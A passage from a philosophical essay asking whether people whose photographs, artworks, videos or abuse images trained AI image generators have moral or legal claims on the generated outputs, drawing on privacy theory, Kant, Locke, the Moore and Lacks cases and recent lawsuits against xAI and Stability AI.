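So developers can build an image generator without artists' work and teach it a style with a few paintings. This weakens the claim of artists in general and strengthens the claim of the few whose paintings the developer adds. The result also matters for people like Marta, because the model learned its basic abilities from photographs. No similar experiment has removed all photographs of people, but a model trained without them could hardly draw people well.

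A model may need a group of people without needing any single member, but that need alone doesn't give the group a claim to the output. Many overlapping groups are indispensable, including photographers, caption writers and the people in the pictures, and if being indispensable were enough, each group would have a claim to all of the output. A model also can't run without electricity, but the power company has a claim to payment because it sold the electricity, not because the model needs it.

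A group must also be able to hold a claim. Kagan asks whether members inherit a group's duties, given that "I am not the group", and the same question arises for claims. A First Nations people with its own institutions can decide how others may use photographs of its members, and can refuse or negotiate on their behalf. The group of everyone who has ever stood near a fruit stall has no such institutions, so it can't do any of this. Dividing the claim into equal shares would avoid the need for a group decision, but it assumes that each person had a claim to begin with.

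In *Diffusing the Creator*, Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023) propose that credit for an output belongs in the first instance to a collective. Their *collective-centred creation* view, which they developed further in 2024, counts users, developers, the makers of training data and even the AI system as possible members. The strength of each member's claim depends on what that member contributed. One factor is how redundant the contribution was, which they test by imagining the output without it. Others include control, originality, effort and how directly someone was involved. None of these is strictly necessary, so attribution decay would weaken an illustrator's claim without always removing it. If a model can imitate her style only because it trained on her drawings, her claim might be quite strong.

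This approach is more plausible than looking for a single creator, but it gives most data subjects little support for a claim. Marta contributed no originality or effort to the photograph and had no control over the result, so any credit for it belongs mainly to whoever took it. Khosrowi and colleagues also don't try to settle who should be paid or hold copyright, and a person could deserve some credit for a picture without being owed anything for it.

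### Debts that human artists owe

Defenders of AI often reply that human artists also depend on countless other people. In 2023, Gizmodo summarised their argument as saying that creative people draw inspiration from everyone who came before them, so AI may do so too. In *What does it mean that AI is “remixing existing work”?* (2025), an origami designer adds that if AI merely remixes existing work, origami even more obviously does.

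The comparison also applies to data subjects. A painter who has spent forty years looking at markets has learned from thousands of stallholders how people stand, carry crates and hold out change. Her paintings depend on these people as a group, though on hardly any of them individually. None of them has a claim on her work. Such claims would be too great a burden, because she would have to find and pay everyone she had ever watched before she could sell a painting.

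One response is that people usually know their influences, while a diffusion model uses all its training data in ways nobody fully understands. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* draws this contrast. The response seems weak, because a painter has forgotten most of the faces she learned from and wouldn't owe those people anything if she remembered them.

A better response is that the scale differs. A painter finishes a few dozen pictures a year and may teach others in turn, whereas a company can sell millions of pictures that compete with the people whose work it used. Kaptur reports that two US judges disagreed in June 2025, partly because of this difference in scale, over whether training is like teaching schoolchildren to write. But competition harms illustrators whether or not their drawings were in the training data, and it gives Marta, who sells fruit, no grounds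 for complaint.

The reply about human artists therefore succeeds against claims that rest only on influence, but not against claims about how someone obtained the material. If the painter had learned to paint faces from a stolen family album, she would owe the family something even if none of their faces appeared in her paintings.

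## Does it wrong people to be used when nothing of them appears?

The painter with the stolen album wronged the family by learning from it, but it is less clear whether she wrongs them again each time she paints a stranger. Theories of privacy, dignity and exploitation offer reasons to object when a developer copies Marta's photograph and trains a model on it. Most of those reasons don't apply when the model generates a picture in which Marta doesn't appear.

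### Privacy and the setting in which people share

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information, rather than to secrecy. Under contextual integrity, a patient keeps her privacy when she describes her symptoms to a doctor, but the doctor violates it by passing them on to her employer. Marta might therefore have a privacy complaint about the use of a photograph even though it was already online.

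*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) divides a norm of this kind into five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of them can breach the norm. If ten shoppers each glimpse the contents of your trolley on different days, nobody has violated your privacy. A company that records the contents every time may well have violated it, even though it sees only what the shoppers saw.

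Suppose that Marta's cousin took the photograph and posted it on a family blog. The expected recipients were relatives and friends, who might pass it round the family. A scraper delivers it to a company none of them has heard of, for a purpose unrelated to them. That breaches the norms of the blog, even though anyone could have opened the page. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) similarly objects that people never consented to AI training on data that is technically "public".

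When the cousin posted the photograph, people already had expectations about what strangers could do with family pictures, though the developer might reply that no norms existed then for training image generators. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues that treating AI as new ethical ground encourages developers to disregard norms like those for family pictures.

Breaking an established norm isn't always wrong. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then compares the old and new practices by the interests of everyone affected, by general ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Doctors may report an infectious disease against a patient's wishes because stopping its spread is one of the purposes of healthcare. A developer could similarly defend training a diagnostic model on hospital scans. That defence is far weaker for training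 an image generator on family snapshots, because people share those to keep in touch with relatives and the generator doesn't help them do that.

The theory is much less help against outputs, because it applies to flows of information about somebody, and a picture of an invented fruit seller contains no information about Marta. Nissenbaum also extends it to what companies infer. When the retailer Target worked out from shopping records which customers were pregnant, the loose norms for shopping records did not automatically cover what it had inferred. She thinks such inferences may also justify tighter limits on the records themselves. This would help Marta if a model guessed something about her, but a picture of an invented fruit seller is not a guess about anyone.

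Nissenbaum also admits that the theory does not cover raw signals such as mouse clicks, because they have no meaning on their own. The effect of Marta's photograph on a model's weights is similar. Unless the model has memorized the photograph, nobody could learn anything about her from that effect.

The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth part to the norms, the use that the recipient makes of the information, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. A norm could then forbid using family photographs to build commercial products. But the developer would break that norm when training the model, not when later selling a picture it generates, because the model doesn't use the photographs again after training.

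Even for training, it can be hard to say what the theory implies. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis explains that a judge would first have to compare a new technology with a familiar setting, as scholars have compared search engines with public libraries. A training set could be compared with an art school, a library or a data broker's files, and each comparison suggests a different answer. Diamantis expects that companies with money and experienced lawyers would usually get the comparison they want. This is mainly an objection to using the theory in court, and Diamantis doesn't claim that any other theory would do better. But someone who applies the theory in good faith outside court also has to choose a comparison.

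### What a group can object to

Other writers think privacy can belong to groups. *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, raises the concern that analysts often want to know about a type of person and don't care who the individuals are. Floridi has compared most of us to sardines. Fishermen are after the whole shoal, so protecting each fish separately doesn't address the threat.

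A militia could use anonymous phone records to find where a displaced people is sheltering. This would endanger everyone in the group, even if nobody in the records could be identified. Differential privacy might not help, because it leaves the pattern of the group visible.

Unlike contextual integrity, group privacy applies to outputs that show no real person. Suppose a First Nations people keeps a ceremony from outsiders, and a model trained on leaked photographs generates a convincing picture of it with invented participants. The people as a whole can object that the picture exposes something they had a right to keep to themselves, even though none of them appears in it.

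However, this complaint doesn't depend on being in the training data. A member who has never been photographed can object just as strongly as one whose picture the developer scraped. If a model always draws market traders in Recife as dirty or dishonest, Marta could object as a trader, but having her own photograph in the training data wouldn't strengthen her objection.

In *Mean Images* (2023), the artist Hito Steyerl describes asking Stable Diffusion for a picture of herself. Photographs of her were in LAION-5B, and the model generated an unflattering, aged face. She calls such pictures "mean" because they are averages and unkind. They remind her of the composite portraits made by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who overlaid photographs of convicts to find the face of a typical criminal.

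Steyerl's picture was supposed to show her, so she could object to it as a bad likeness. Her argument is more interesting for pictures that aren't meant to show anyone in particular. Galton's composites showed no real convict, but he used each convict's face as evidence for a theory about what was wrong with such men. A convict could reasonably resent that, even if he couldn't recognize himself in the composite.

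The convict's complaint usually fits a data subject less well. An image generator isn't an average in Galton's simple sense, but the more important difference is that Galton set out to define a criminal type, while the developer of a general image generator usually has no theory about fruit sellers. If the developer knows that the model produces demeaning images of fruit sellers and sells it anyway, the complaint fits better, but then every fruit seller has much the same complaint, whether or not she was in the data.

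### Using someone merely as a means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. The word "merely" matters because we use people as means all the time. A customer uses a fruit seller to get mangoes, which is fine because the seller agrees to the sale and has her own reasons for it. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) applies Kant's principle to artists whose work developers used without asking.

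Marta didn't know that anyone was using her photograph. On the philosopher Onora O'Neill's well-known reading of Kant, we use people merely as means when we treat them in a way they could not possibly consent to, as when we deceive them. Someone who doesn't know what is happening can't agree or refuse, so Marta's ignorance seems to make the developer's conduct worse.

But ignorance alone can't make a use wrong. A tourist who can't find the way out of a station may follow a commuter who seems to know it. The commuter never finds out, and the tourist has done nothing wrong. A doctor who secretly tests a drug on a patient also uses someone who doesn't know, but the doctor seriously wrongs the patient. The difference is that the patient had a right to refuse and the commuter didn't. To apply Kant's principle to Marta, we first need to know whether she had a right to refuse the use of her photograph,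 and the principle by itself doesn't settle that.

If she did have such a right, attribution decay would not excuse violating it. Taking something without permission can be wrong even if its use makes no noticeable difference, as with the pint of water from her kitchen.

The argument still applies only to training. A user who later asks for a picture of a fruit seller isn't using Marta, in the ordinary sense, any more than someone who buys a house uses the people who built it. If the builders were forced to work, the buyer may owe them something, but that would be because of what the buyer gained.

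### Authority over one's own features

Deepfakes are a useful comparison because they can seem wrong even when they do no harm. In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) discusses a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman from photographs she put online. She can never find out, and nobody else can ever see it. Kirkpatrick thinks this still wrongs her, much as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner even if he breaks nothing and leaves no trace. He concedes that not everyone shares this intuition.

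His explanation is the *authority interest view*, which holds that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image and other identifying features. He compares a deepfake with a forged cheque. Suppose Ana owes Bruno £50 and means to pay, but he steals her chequebook, forges her signature and pays himself the £50. Although Bruno takes only what he is owed, he wrongs Ana by making a decision that was hers to make.

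Some of Kirkpatrick's wording suggests that this view could apply even when none of Marta's features appear in the output. He says that we have an interest in deciding whether our biometric data (measurable features of the face, voice and so on) becomes "raw material" for generating new media. Training on Marta's face would seem to violate that interest whatever the model later produced.

However, his reason for recognising the interest is narrower. He thinks people need sole authorship of whatever is presented as their own actions. A deepfake makes it seem that a woman did something she never did, or at least did not do on that occasion. A picture of an invented fruit seller attributes no action to Marta, so his reason does not apply to her.

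Kirkpatrick also denies that we have a general right against other people's use of our image. You may show a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger whose haircut you like, and a hobbyist may paint a celebrity from a photograph. He says these uses are permissible because a person interprets the image through their own skill, whereas deepfake software processes the subject's features to simulate her. Training fits neither case neatly, because software processes Marta's features, as it would for a deepfake, but the result, like the haircut, doesn't simulate her.

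The haircut seems the closer comparison. The stranger has no complaint because nobody will mistake the person with the new haircut for her, and it would be odd if she gained one because a machine did the cutting. Someone could still insist that authority over one's features matters for its own sake, like authority over one's home, but they would need a new argument, since Kirkpatrick's argument from authorship doesn't support that claim.

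Calls for legal reform often have the same limit. Madung, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, proposes a "right not to be generated" in response to the scandal that began in December 2025, when users of the chatbot Grok had it undress real women and children in photographs. The proposed right concerns real, identifiable people, and Madung explicitly contrasts such cases with drawing generic figures. This limits the proposal even though Madung locates the harm in the processing as well as the distribution, which seems broad enough to cover training.

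### Is AI art stolen labour?

The best-developed argument about exploitation concerns artists. Goetze distinguishes several things they might mean when they call AI art theft, and argues that the central complaint is that developers steal their labour. AI art isn't a heist, because nobody has taken the artists' pictures away. Copying a picture or imitating a style can be plagiarism, but many outputs do neither.

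The argument comes from John Locke, who held that people own themselves and their labour, and so own what they make by working on materials they are free to use. For an artist, these materials include stories, techniques and older works in the public domain. On this view, taking her drawings to build a model is like stealing a farmer's wheat to bake bread, as one of the protesting artists said, because the baker also works but had no right to the wheat.

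If training on an artist's drawings without asking is like baking bread with stolen wheat, then the outputs are implicated too, because the bread is made of the wheat. But baking uses up the farmer's wheat, while the artist still has the drawings after a model generates a picture. And if using other people's drawings without asking were always theft, most human art would be stolen too.

Goetze gives two replies to this problem. The first is that artists share their work on the understanding that other artists will learn from it. That understanding didn't cover copying billions of works to train AI, so developers needed explicit consent. The second reply, about fairness, draws on Locke, who allowed people to take from what is common only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Image generators work so fast and at such a scale that they may leave artists without a living, while the profits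 go to companies that were already rich. Goetze thinks this injustice would remain even if developers paid royalties.

Shoemaker (2024) disagrees, holding that AI harms artists in the same way that competition from other artists does. Replying to this debate in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Bozenhard (2026) credits Shoemaker with stressing that human artists also draw on and imitate existing work, often unavoidably. An illustrator can lose commissions to a cheaper human rival who learned from her drawings, and she can't accuse the rival of theft.

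Shoemaker's objection is strong against Goetze's second reply. Hand weavers lost their living to power looms, which may have been unjust, but the owners of the looms hadn't stolen anything from them. An illustrator would lose the same commissions to a model that had never trained on her drawings, and the *Opt-In Art* experiment suggests that such a model could compete with her. The right remedy for lost livelihoods might be public support for everyone displaced, whether or not they were in the training data.

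The objection has less force against the first reply. A rival illustrator learned from the drawings in a way the artist expected and probably accepted when she published them, while the developer used them in a way she didn't. Shoemaker could answer that the artist's expectations don't decide what others may do, since an author who expects only praise has no right to stop a hostile review. That is true, so Goetze needs to show that the expectation was legitimate as well as common. But this disagreement is about the norms of sharing and doesn't depend on whether AI competes with artists.

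### A right to restrict training

*The Right to Restrict AI Training* (McIntyre, 2026) offers two arguments about whether we can give people a right to refuse AI training without also stopping other people from learning. Bozenhard summarises and criticises both.

The first argument supposes that creators have a strong right over their work, similar to a patent, which covers uses other than copying. When humans learn from that work, their right to freedom of thought usually outweighs the creator's right. It would be intolerable if you needed permission to learn from a painting you had seen. A model has no moral status, and therefore no freedom of thought to outweigh the creator's right. McIntyre likes the structure of this argument but doubts that creators have such a strong right.

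Another gap is that developers and users do have moral status. They may claim freedom to study the world with machines, as astronomers do with telescopes. That isn't quite freedom of thought, but it must still be weighed against the creator's right, even if the model itself has no rights.

McIntyre's preferred argument compares websites with art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at its paintings but forbid them to take photographs. Similarly, the owner of a website may let people browse but forbid software that collects training data. The argument doesn't require any new right over artworks. It also offers a natural way to treat humans and machines differently, because it restricts a technology instead of what anyone may learn.

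Bozenhard objects that this right belongs to the owner of the site, who often isn't the artist. McIntyre expects artists to negotiate with the owners, but few artists have the bargaining power. Most depend on galleries and large platforms to be seen, and the gallery owner may be the one taking the photographs. Meta has trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out.

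Bozenhard proposes a different basis, *inspirational responsibility*, which is creators' responsibility for how they use one another's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, blame a plagiarist, and ask either for reasons. We can't do this with an AI model, because it isn't a person. Bozenhard argues that this kind of responsibility keeps creative life healthy, which gives us a reason to restrict AI training but not human learning.

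The obvious reply is that the people who build and use the model can answer for it, just as we hold the photographer responsible rather than the camera. Bozenhard worries that this would spread responsibility over too many people. That may be so for an individual output, but a company that decides to scrape a site can give reasons for doing so. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow. Even if training weakens responsibility, we would need a further argument to show that each artist may veto the training.

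### What carries over to people who are only depicted

Marta did not make the photograph, so Locke's argument gives any claim over it to her cousin. Owning your body doesn't give you ownership of every image of it. If it did, a tourist would need permission from everyone on a busy street before photographing it. So Locke's premise of self-ownership doesn't give Marta a claim to the photograph, even though her face is more obviously hers than a drawing is an artist's.

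The argument about lost income doesn't help her either. Shoemaker's objection applies even to people who earn their living by appearing in pictures, such as stock photo models. (Adult performers are a special case.) A model who posed for thousands of stock photos did real work, and companies may now generate pictures instead of hiring her, but she would lose the same jobs if the developer had trained only on pictures of other models.

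McIntyre's argument from freedom of thought would apply here if Marta already had a right against the use of her image. It would limit that right so that a painter could remember her face freely but a developer would have to ask. It can't establish the right itself. The gallery argument applies more directly, since her cousin could block scrapers from the family blog and the owner of a covered market could ban photography for AI training. Bozenhard's criticism is then even stronger, because Marta controls neither the blog nor the market and may not even know that the photograph exists.

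Inspirational responsibility concerns relations between creators, and Marta isn't a creator. But photographers also have responsibilities to the people they photograph, such as not humiliating them. If Bozenhard's idea were extended to cover these, Marta's cousin would have duties to her. It is harder to see what duty the maker of an unrelated picture would have to her.

Goetze's point about the understanding on which people share things carries over best. Goetze supports it with theories of privacy, including Nissenbaum's, and compares artists with Facebook users who share details of their lives with friends and then find advertisers using those details. That comparison doesn't depend on anyone having made art. So the part of the exploitation argument that helps Marta is really the argument from contextual integrity, which supports an objection to scraping and training but not to the pictures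 the model produces.

### Keeping the benefit of a wrong

A wrong can still matter after it is over. If someone gives you a stolen bicycle, you didn't steal it, but you can't keep it once you know it was stolen. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt argues more broadly that people who benefit from an injustice can owe its victims something even if they took no part in it and never received a stolen object. He argues that if we sincerely condemn an injustice, we can't consistently keep what we gained from it while the victims go without redress.

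This principle could apply to outputs in a way that the mere-means argument can't. A company that sells its model's pictures benefits from how it trained the model, whatever the pictures show. If the training wronged Marta, the company might owe her some of the proceeds even from a drawing of a bicycle pump.

Critics doubt that innocent people owe anything merely because they benefited. Robert Fullinwider gives the example of a man who orders a new driveway, but while he is away an enemy secretly changes the instructions and the builders pave his neighbour's driveway instead. The neighbour gains from a wrong, but Fullinwider thinks he isn't obliged to pay for a driveway he never asked for. Other critics, including Carl Knight and Robert Huseby, question why gains from injustice should matter more than gains from luck. If two people are equally rich and a victim needs help, it may seem arbitrary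 to make the one who gained from injustice pay rather than the one who was lucky.

These objections are a good defense of a student who uses an image generator for a school poster, but they offer little defense of a company that scraped the photographs itself. Holding the company liable requires only the much less controversial principle that wrongdoers shouldn't profit from their own wrongs. Companies that build products on somebody else's model are in between, and they are harder to defend the more they know about how the developer got its data.

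It is harder to say what the company gained by wronging Marta, since the other photographs were enough for it to earn the same without hers. One solution is to look at costs instead of revenue. The company saved whatever it would have had to pay or do to get her permission, and it made the same kind of saving on every photograph, including those it turned out not to need.

Campaigners may not like this solution, because it supports a debt to Marta for using her photograph without permission, but not a share in each picture the model generates. The developer saves the same amount whether the model generates ten pictures or ten billion. That amount might also be very small. If Marta would have let the developer use the photograph for a few cents, she may be able to claim only that much on this basis, although she might be owed more for the loss of her right to say no.

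### Moore's spleen and Lacks's cells

Courts have faced a similar question about human tissue. In 1976 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. Moore later alleged in court that his doctor, David Golde, had already seen that the cells could be valuable. For seven years Moore travelled from Seattle for follow-up visits, where Golde took more samples. Golde and a colleague developed a *cell line*, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, from Moore's cells. The university patented it and made commercial agreements worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

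In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore could sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interests, but not on the ground that the cells were still Moore's property. The majority reasoned that the patented cell line was legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body, and that property claims would threaten innocent researchers who later used the cells.

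Moore had also compared his case with those of people who control the commercial use of their likeness. The court rejected the comparison, pointing out that lymphokines, the valuable proteins the cells produced, have the same structure in everyone, unlike a name or a face. The developer makes a similar argument about Marta, whose photograph helped a model learn what fruit sellers in general look like.

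Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, pointing out that a right to be told lets a patient refuse, but doesn't let him demand a share of the profits as a condition of agreeing. Mosk also thought it unjust for everyone involved to profit except the person whose body supplied the cells. Under the majority's rule, Moore had a claim about how the doctor obtained his cells but no claim to the product. Data subjects often make these two kinds of claim together.

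Henrietta Lacks's family eventually had more success. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her cervical cancer without her knowledge, and she died later that year. Her cells became HeLa, the first human cell line to keep dividing indefinitely, and laboratories around the world still use it. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells HeLa products, for *unjust enrichment*, meaning a gain that would be unjust to keep. The company had not taken the cells itself, but the estate argued that it knew where they came from.

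Henrietta Lacks's estate and Thermo Fisher settled in August 2023 on confidential terms, so no court decided whether the estate was right. The estate then sued Ultragenyx, which uses HeLa cells to make gene therapies, and in May 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss that claim. The ruling wasn't final, but it shows that a court can take seriously a claim about benefiting from the cells decades after they were taken, even against a company that had no part in taking them.

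Henrietta Lacks doesn't appear in a gene therapy made using her cells, so these cases suggest that people can have a claim on products in which they don't appear. But the cases differ from Marta's in two ways. HeLa cells contain Lacks's genome, and when researchers published it in 2013 without asking her relatives, the family objected that it could reveal facts about their own health. A model that hasn't memorized Marta's photograph contains nothing comparable. Also, nobody disputes that the cells came from Lacks, whereas a picture from a large model usually has no identifiable source.

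The two cases also differ in how replaceable the person was. Scientists now have many other cell lines, so a company might have managed without HeLa. This hardly seems to weaken the Lacks family's claim, because the company actually used Lacks's cells and the other lines were only possible substitutes. Marta's photograph, however, was one of thousands that all helped teach the model the same thing. If her claim resembles the Lacks family's at all, it is because someone took the photograph without asking and made money with it, which would be equally true if the model had never drawn a fruit seller.

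## Is the claim stronger when the training images were intimate or abusive?

Marta can object to the scraping of a family snapshot, but she has hardly any claim over generated pictures in which she doesn't appear. People whose intimate images trained a model may have a stronger claim. Consent matters more for sexual images than for most others, and nobody could have consented to images of child abuse.

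### Whose body is it?

In *The shock of seeing your body used in deepfake porn* (MIT Technology Review), Klein (2026) describes a woman she calls Jennifer, who had made adult videos in her early twenties. In 2023 Jennifer ran a new professional headshot through facial recognition software and found one of those videos with someone else's face on her body. 404 Media points out that every deepfake involves at least two people, though public discussion is mostly about the person whose face appears.

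Cases like Jennifer's are becoming less common. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer for the adult industry, told Klein that performers' bodies appear in identifiable form less and less often. Many tools instead generate a body with models almost certainly trained on performers' videos.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says that US law doesn't really treat a deepfake as invading the privacy of the person whose body it uses if nothing marks the body as hers, "because we don't know who to attribute it to." Some victims have won cases for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but those also depend on identifying the person. The body in a face-swap does belong to a particular person, even if she can't prove it's hers. A generated body may not be anyone's in particular if thousands of performers' videos trained the model and leaving out any one of them would hardly change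 the result.

It is also hard to prove that a model was trained on a particular person's videos. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls these systems "a black box", but thinks it reasonable to assume that developers use online pornography because there is so much of it. That is good evidence that performers' videos are used in general, but much weaker evidence that any one performer's were. Anti-piracy companies can't do much about this. Takedown Piracy has fingerprinted more than half a billion videos and can recognise a copy even if someone has replaced the performer's face, but a newly generated body normally contains no copied footage.

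Stephen Casper, who researches deepfakes at MIT, argues that training on videos from ten years ago is in a sense nonconsensual, even if it turns out to be legal, because it doesn't respect what performers could reasonably expect at the time. A publisher might reply that some performers signed contracts allowing it to use their videos with any technology discovered later. Klein points out that such clauses seemed harmless when they meant moving the same content from VHS to DVD. But a model trained on the videos creates new content that could replace the performer's work. A developer that scraped the videos also can't rely on a contract between the performer and her publisher.

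Casper's argument resembles the one from contextual integrity. His argument is weaker in one way for performers than for Marta, because they published their videos for strangers to use sexually, and the new use is sexual too. But performers choose which scenes to do, and agreeing to one video isn't agreeing to sexual images in general. Either way, his argument is an objection to the training.

### Can a picture be "of" someone it doesn't resemble?

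Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, makes an argument that might extend to outputs. Benn argues that an image can be of you because it looks like you or because it has a *material connection* to you, as a photograph does by recording light from your body. A photograph too blurred for you to recognise yourself is still a photograph of you. Editing doesn't end the connection either. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and the results were still portraits of their sitters. Benn concludes that anyone who turns a photograph of you into pornography needs your consent, whether or not people can recognise you and whether or not the original was sexual.

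This gives Jennifer a claim even if nobody could have recognised her. Benn is more cautious about heavily altered images. If one pixel of your photograph supplies the skin colour for a picture of someone else, the connection may be too weak to matter. Benn adds in a note on generative models that if the connection never breaks, everyone whose images trained a model could object to any pornography generated with it.

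The connection probably breaks in most cases. Training mixes the effect of one performer's videos with the effects of everyone else's, whereas even the single pixel has a definite source. The output also records no light from her body. Her videos helped cause it, but Benn leaves open whether a purely causal connection is ever enough to require consent.

Even if Benn's argument worked for training, it wouldn't make the claim stronger for people whose training images were intimate. The argument depends on what someone makes from a photograph, not on what the photograph showed, so Marta could object to the model's pornographic outputs on the same grounds as a performer.

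Jennifer also complains that she became "part of somebody else's abuse". A performer could say the same if her videos trained a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In Benn's example, a racist terrorist organisation adopts a handprint you left in wet paint as its symbol. You could understandably object even if nobody knew the handprint was yours. This complaint doesn't require a likeness, and it seems stronger when the app depends on work like the performer's. But it applies only to abusive uses of a model, and the person in the fake nude has a much more serious complaint.

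US federal law doesn't address training AI on performers' videos. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and gives websites 48 hours to remove them, but it doesn't restrict training. Farid warns that people could use the law against performers by falsely reporting their legal videos as nonconsensual.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, published Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The group had found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through LAION-5B, the dataset that also included ordinary photographs of Brazilian and Australian children. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers identified the images by *hashing*,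 which gives each file a kind of digital fingerprint. A thousand images would be about one entry in six million, but the true number is probably higher because the researchers had checked only part of the dataset.

Fortune (2023) reported that the Observatory called on anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and on legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. The cleaned version that LAION released in 2024 was meant to deal with these images too. But Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, point out that early versions of Stable Diffusion had already been trained on data that included some illegal material, and that older models whose developers didn't filter their data are still easy to obtain.

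### Does every output harm survivors again?

Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that training a model on abuse images can revictimise the children in them. One could go further and argue that every output of such a model revictimises them. Survivors suffer again when people view or share a record of their abuse. A developer who trains a model on that record uses it, and its effect remains in the weights. Since every output depends on the weights, every output uses the record again.

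Sharing a record of abuse harms the survivor largely because other people see the abuse and she has to live with knowing that. But nobody sees her in an output that mixes the effects of millions of images and doesn't show her likeness. The argument would also apply to a picture of a bicycle pump from the same model, and it is hard to believe that asking for one harms a survivor.

An output that shows her is very different. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe how people can use AI to make new images of survivors, including those who escaped their abusers long ago. They expect the known effects of sharing abuse images, such as shame and post-traumatic stress, to persist when someone alters or multiplies the images.

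A survivor can reasonably object to a company running and selling a model made partly from images of her abuse, even if its ordinary outputs don't harm her and it would work just as well without those images. Her objection supports withdrawing the model or retraining it without the images, as well as compensating her for the original use, but it doesn't give her a claim on each picture the model generates.

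The survivor's claim is also stronger than Marta's because the developer could never have obtained permission. Marta might have agreed for a few cents, but children can't consent to the use of their images in pornography, and Benn points out that parents can't consent for them. No licence fee could have made the use acceptable, so a payment scheme based on such fees can't settle the survivor's claim.

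### A survivor sues xAI

On August 26, 2026, an abuse survivor suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok generated new images of her, as CyberScoop reported in *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train*. Part of her argument about training is that Grok's terms of service treat whatever people post on X as training material, so abuse images on the site probably entered the data. Like Farid's argument about pornography, this makes it plausible that xAI trained on such images but doesn't prove that it used a particular one.

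Doe has unusually good evidence that the outputs show her. According to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used the fingerprints of known images to identify AI-generated images of her on X. One of the lawyers, Margaret Mabie, says that in many criminal cases nobody can prove that the child in an AI-generated image is real, but that it is possible here because the images belong to a known series.

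If the lawyers are right, this answers the objection that an output may have no link to the survivor. But it doesn't show that the link came from training, because a user could have given Grok an existing image to alter, as the Brazilian schoolgirls' classmates supplied photographs.

The difference matters for the proposed class, which has thousands of members. Doe's lawyer Sarah London wants xAI to answer for training on the abuse images of every survivor in the class, Gizmodo reports. A member who could show only that her images were in the training data would have a claim about training but no link to the outputs. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), the complaint argues that removing individual files isn't enough because their influence on a trained model may persist. That is a good reason to demand changes to the model, but it doesn't establish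 that one person's images have a large influence. xAI did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

In July 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser and its partners added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to an existing lawsuit against xAI. They allege that Stability AI released models trained on abuse images without adequate safeguards, and that other companies built nudify apps on them. According to CyberScoop, they also accuse Stability AI of knowing what its model had trained on. Such knowledge would help show that the company acted recklessly, even if none of the plaintiffs were in the training data.

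### What counts as using a real child?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits which images the government may ban. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban the sale of child sexual abuse material even if it wasn't legally obscene. *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), an appeals court ruling, sets out the Supreme Court's reasons, including that the images are a permanent record of the abuse, so circulating them adds to the harm, and that sales give people a motive to produce more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states ban possession at home too, although it had earlier protected private possession of other obscene material.

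Congress then extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the extension because it covered images made without using real children. The Court did not rule on *morphed* images, which are altered photographs of real children, but it said that they affect those children's interests and are closer to the images in *Ferber*.

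Taken literally, "using" a real child could include training on a photograph of one. But the reasons in *Ferber* don't fit most outputs of such a model. An output isn't a record of a survivor's abuse unless it reproduces a training image or shows her. Whether *Ferber*'s point about motive applies depends on how the developer got the images. Paying for abuse images would encourage more abuse, but a developer who collected them by accident while scraping the web paid nobody.

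A rule that training always counts as use would cover even a picture of a bicycle pump, if the model that generated it was trained on abuse images. Courts could limit the rule to generated sexual images of children, but they would still have to decide whether the abuse images must have contributed to the output, and how much. Federal law on morphed images avoids this problem because it depends on whether an actual child is recognisable from the face or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.

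*Anderegg* shows how courts may treat outputs with no such feature. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion to generate illegal images. On August 25, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of one charge, for possessing the images at home. The government had conceded that the images didn't depict an actual child and couldn't be linked to one, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training on abuse images could provide a link. Prosecutors in another case might not concede this, but they would then need evidence about the particular model and its training data.

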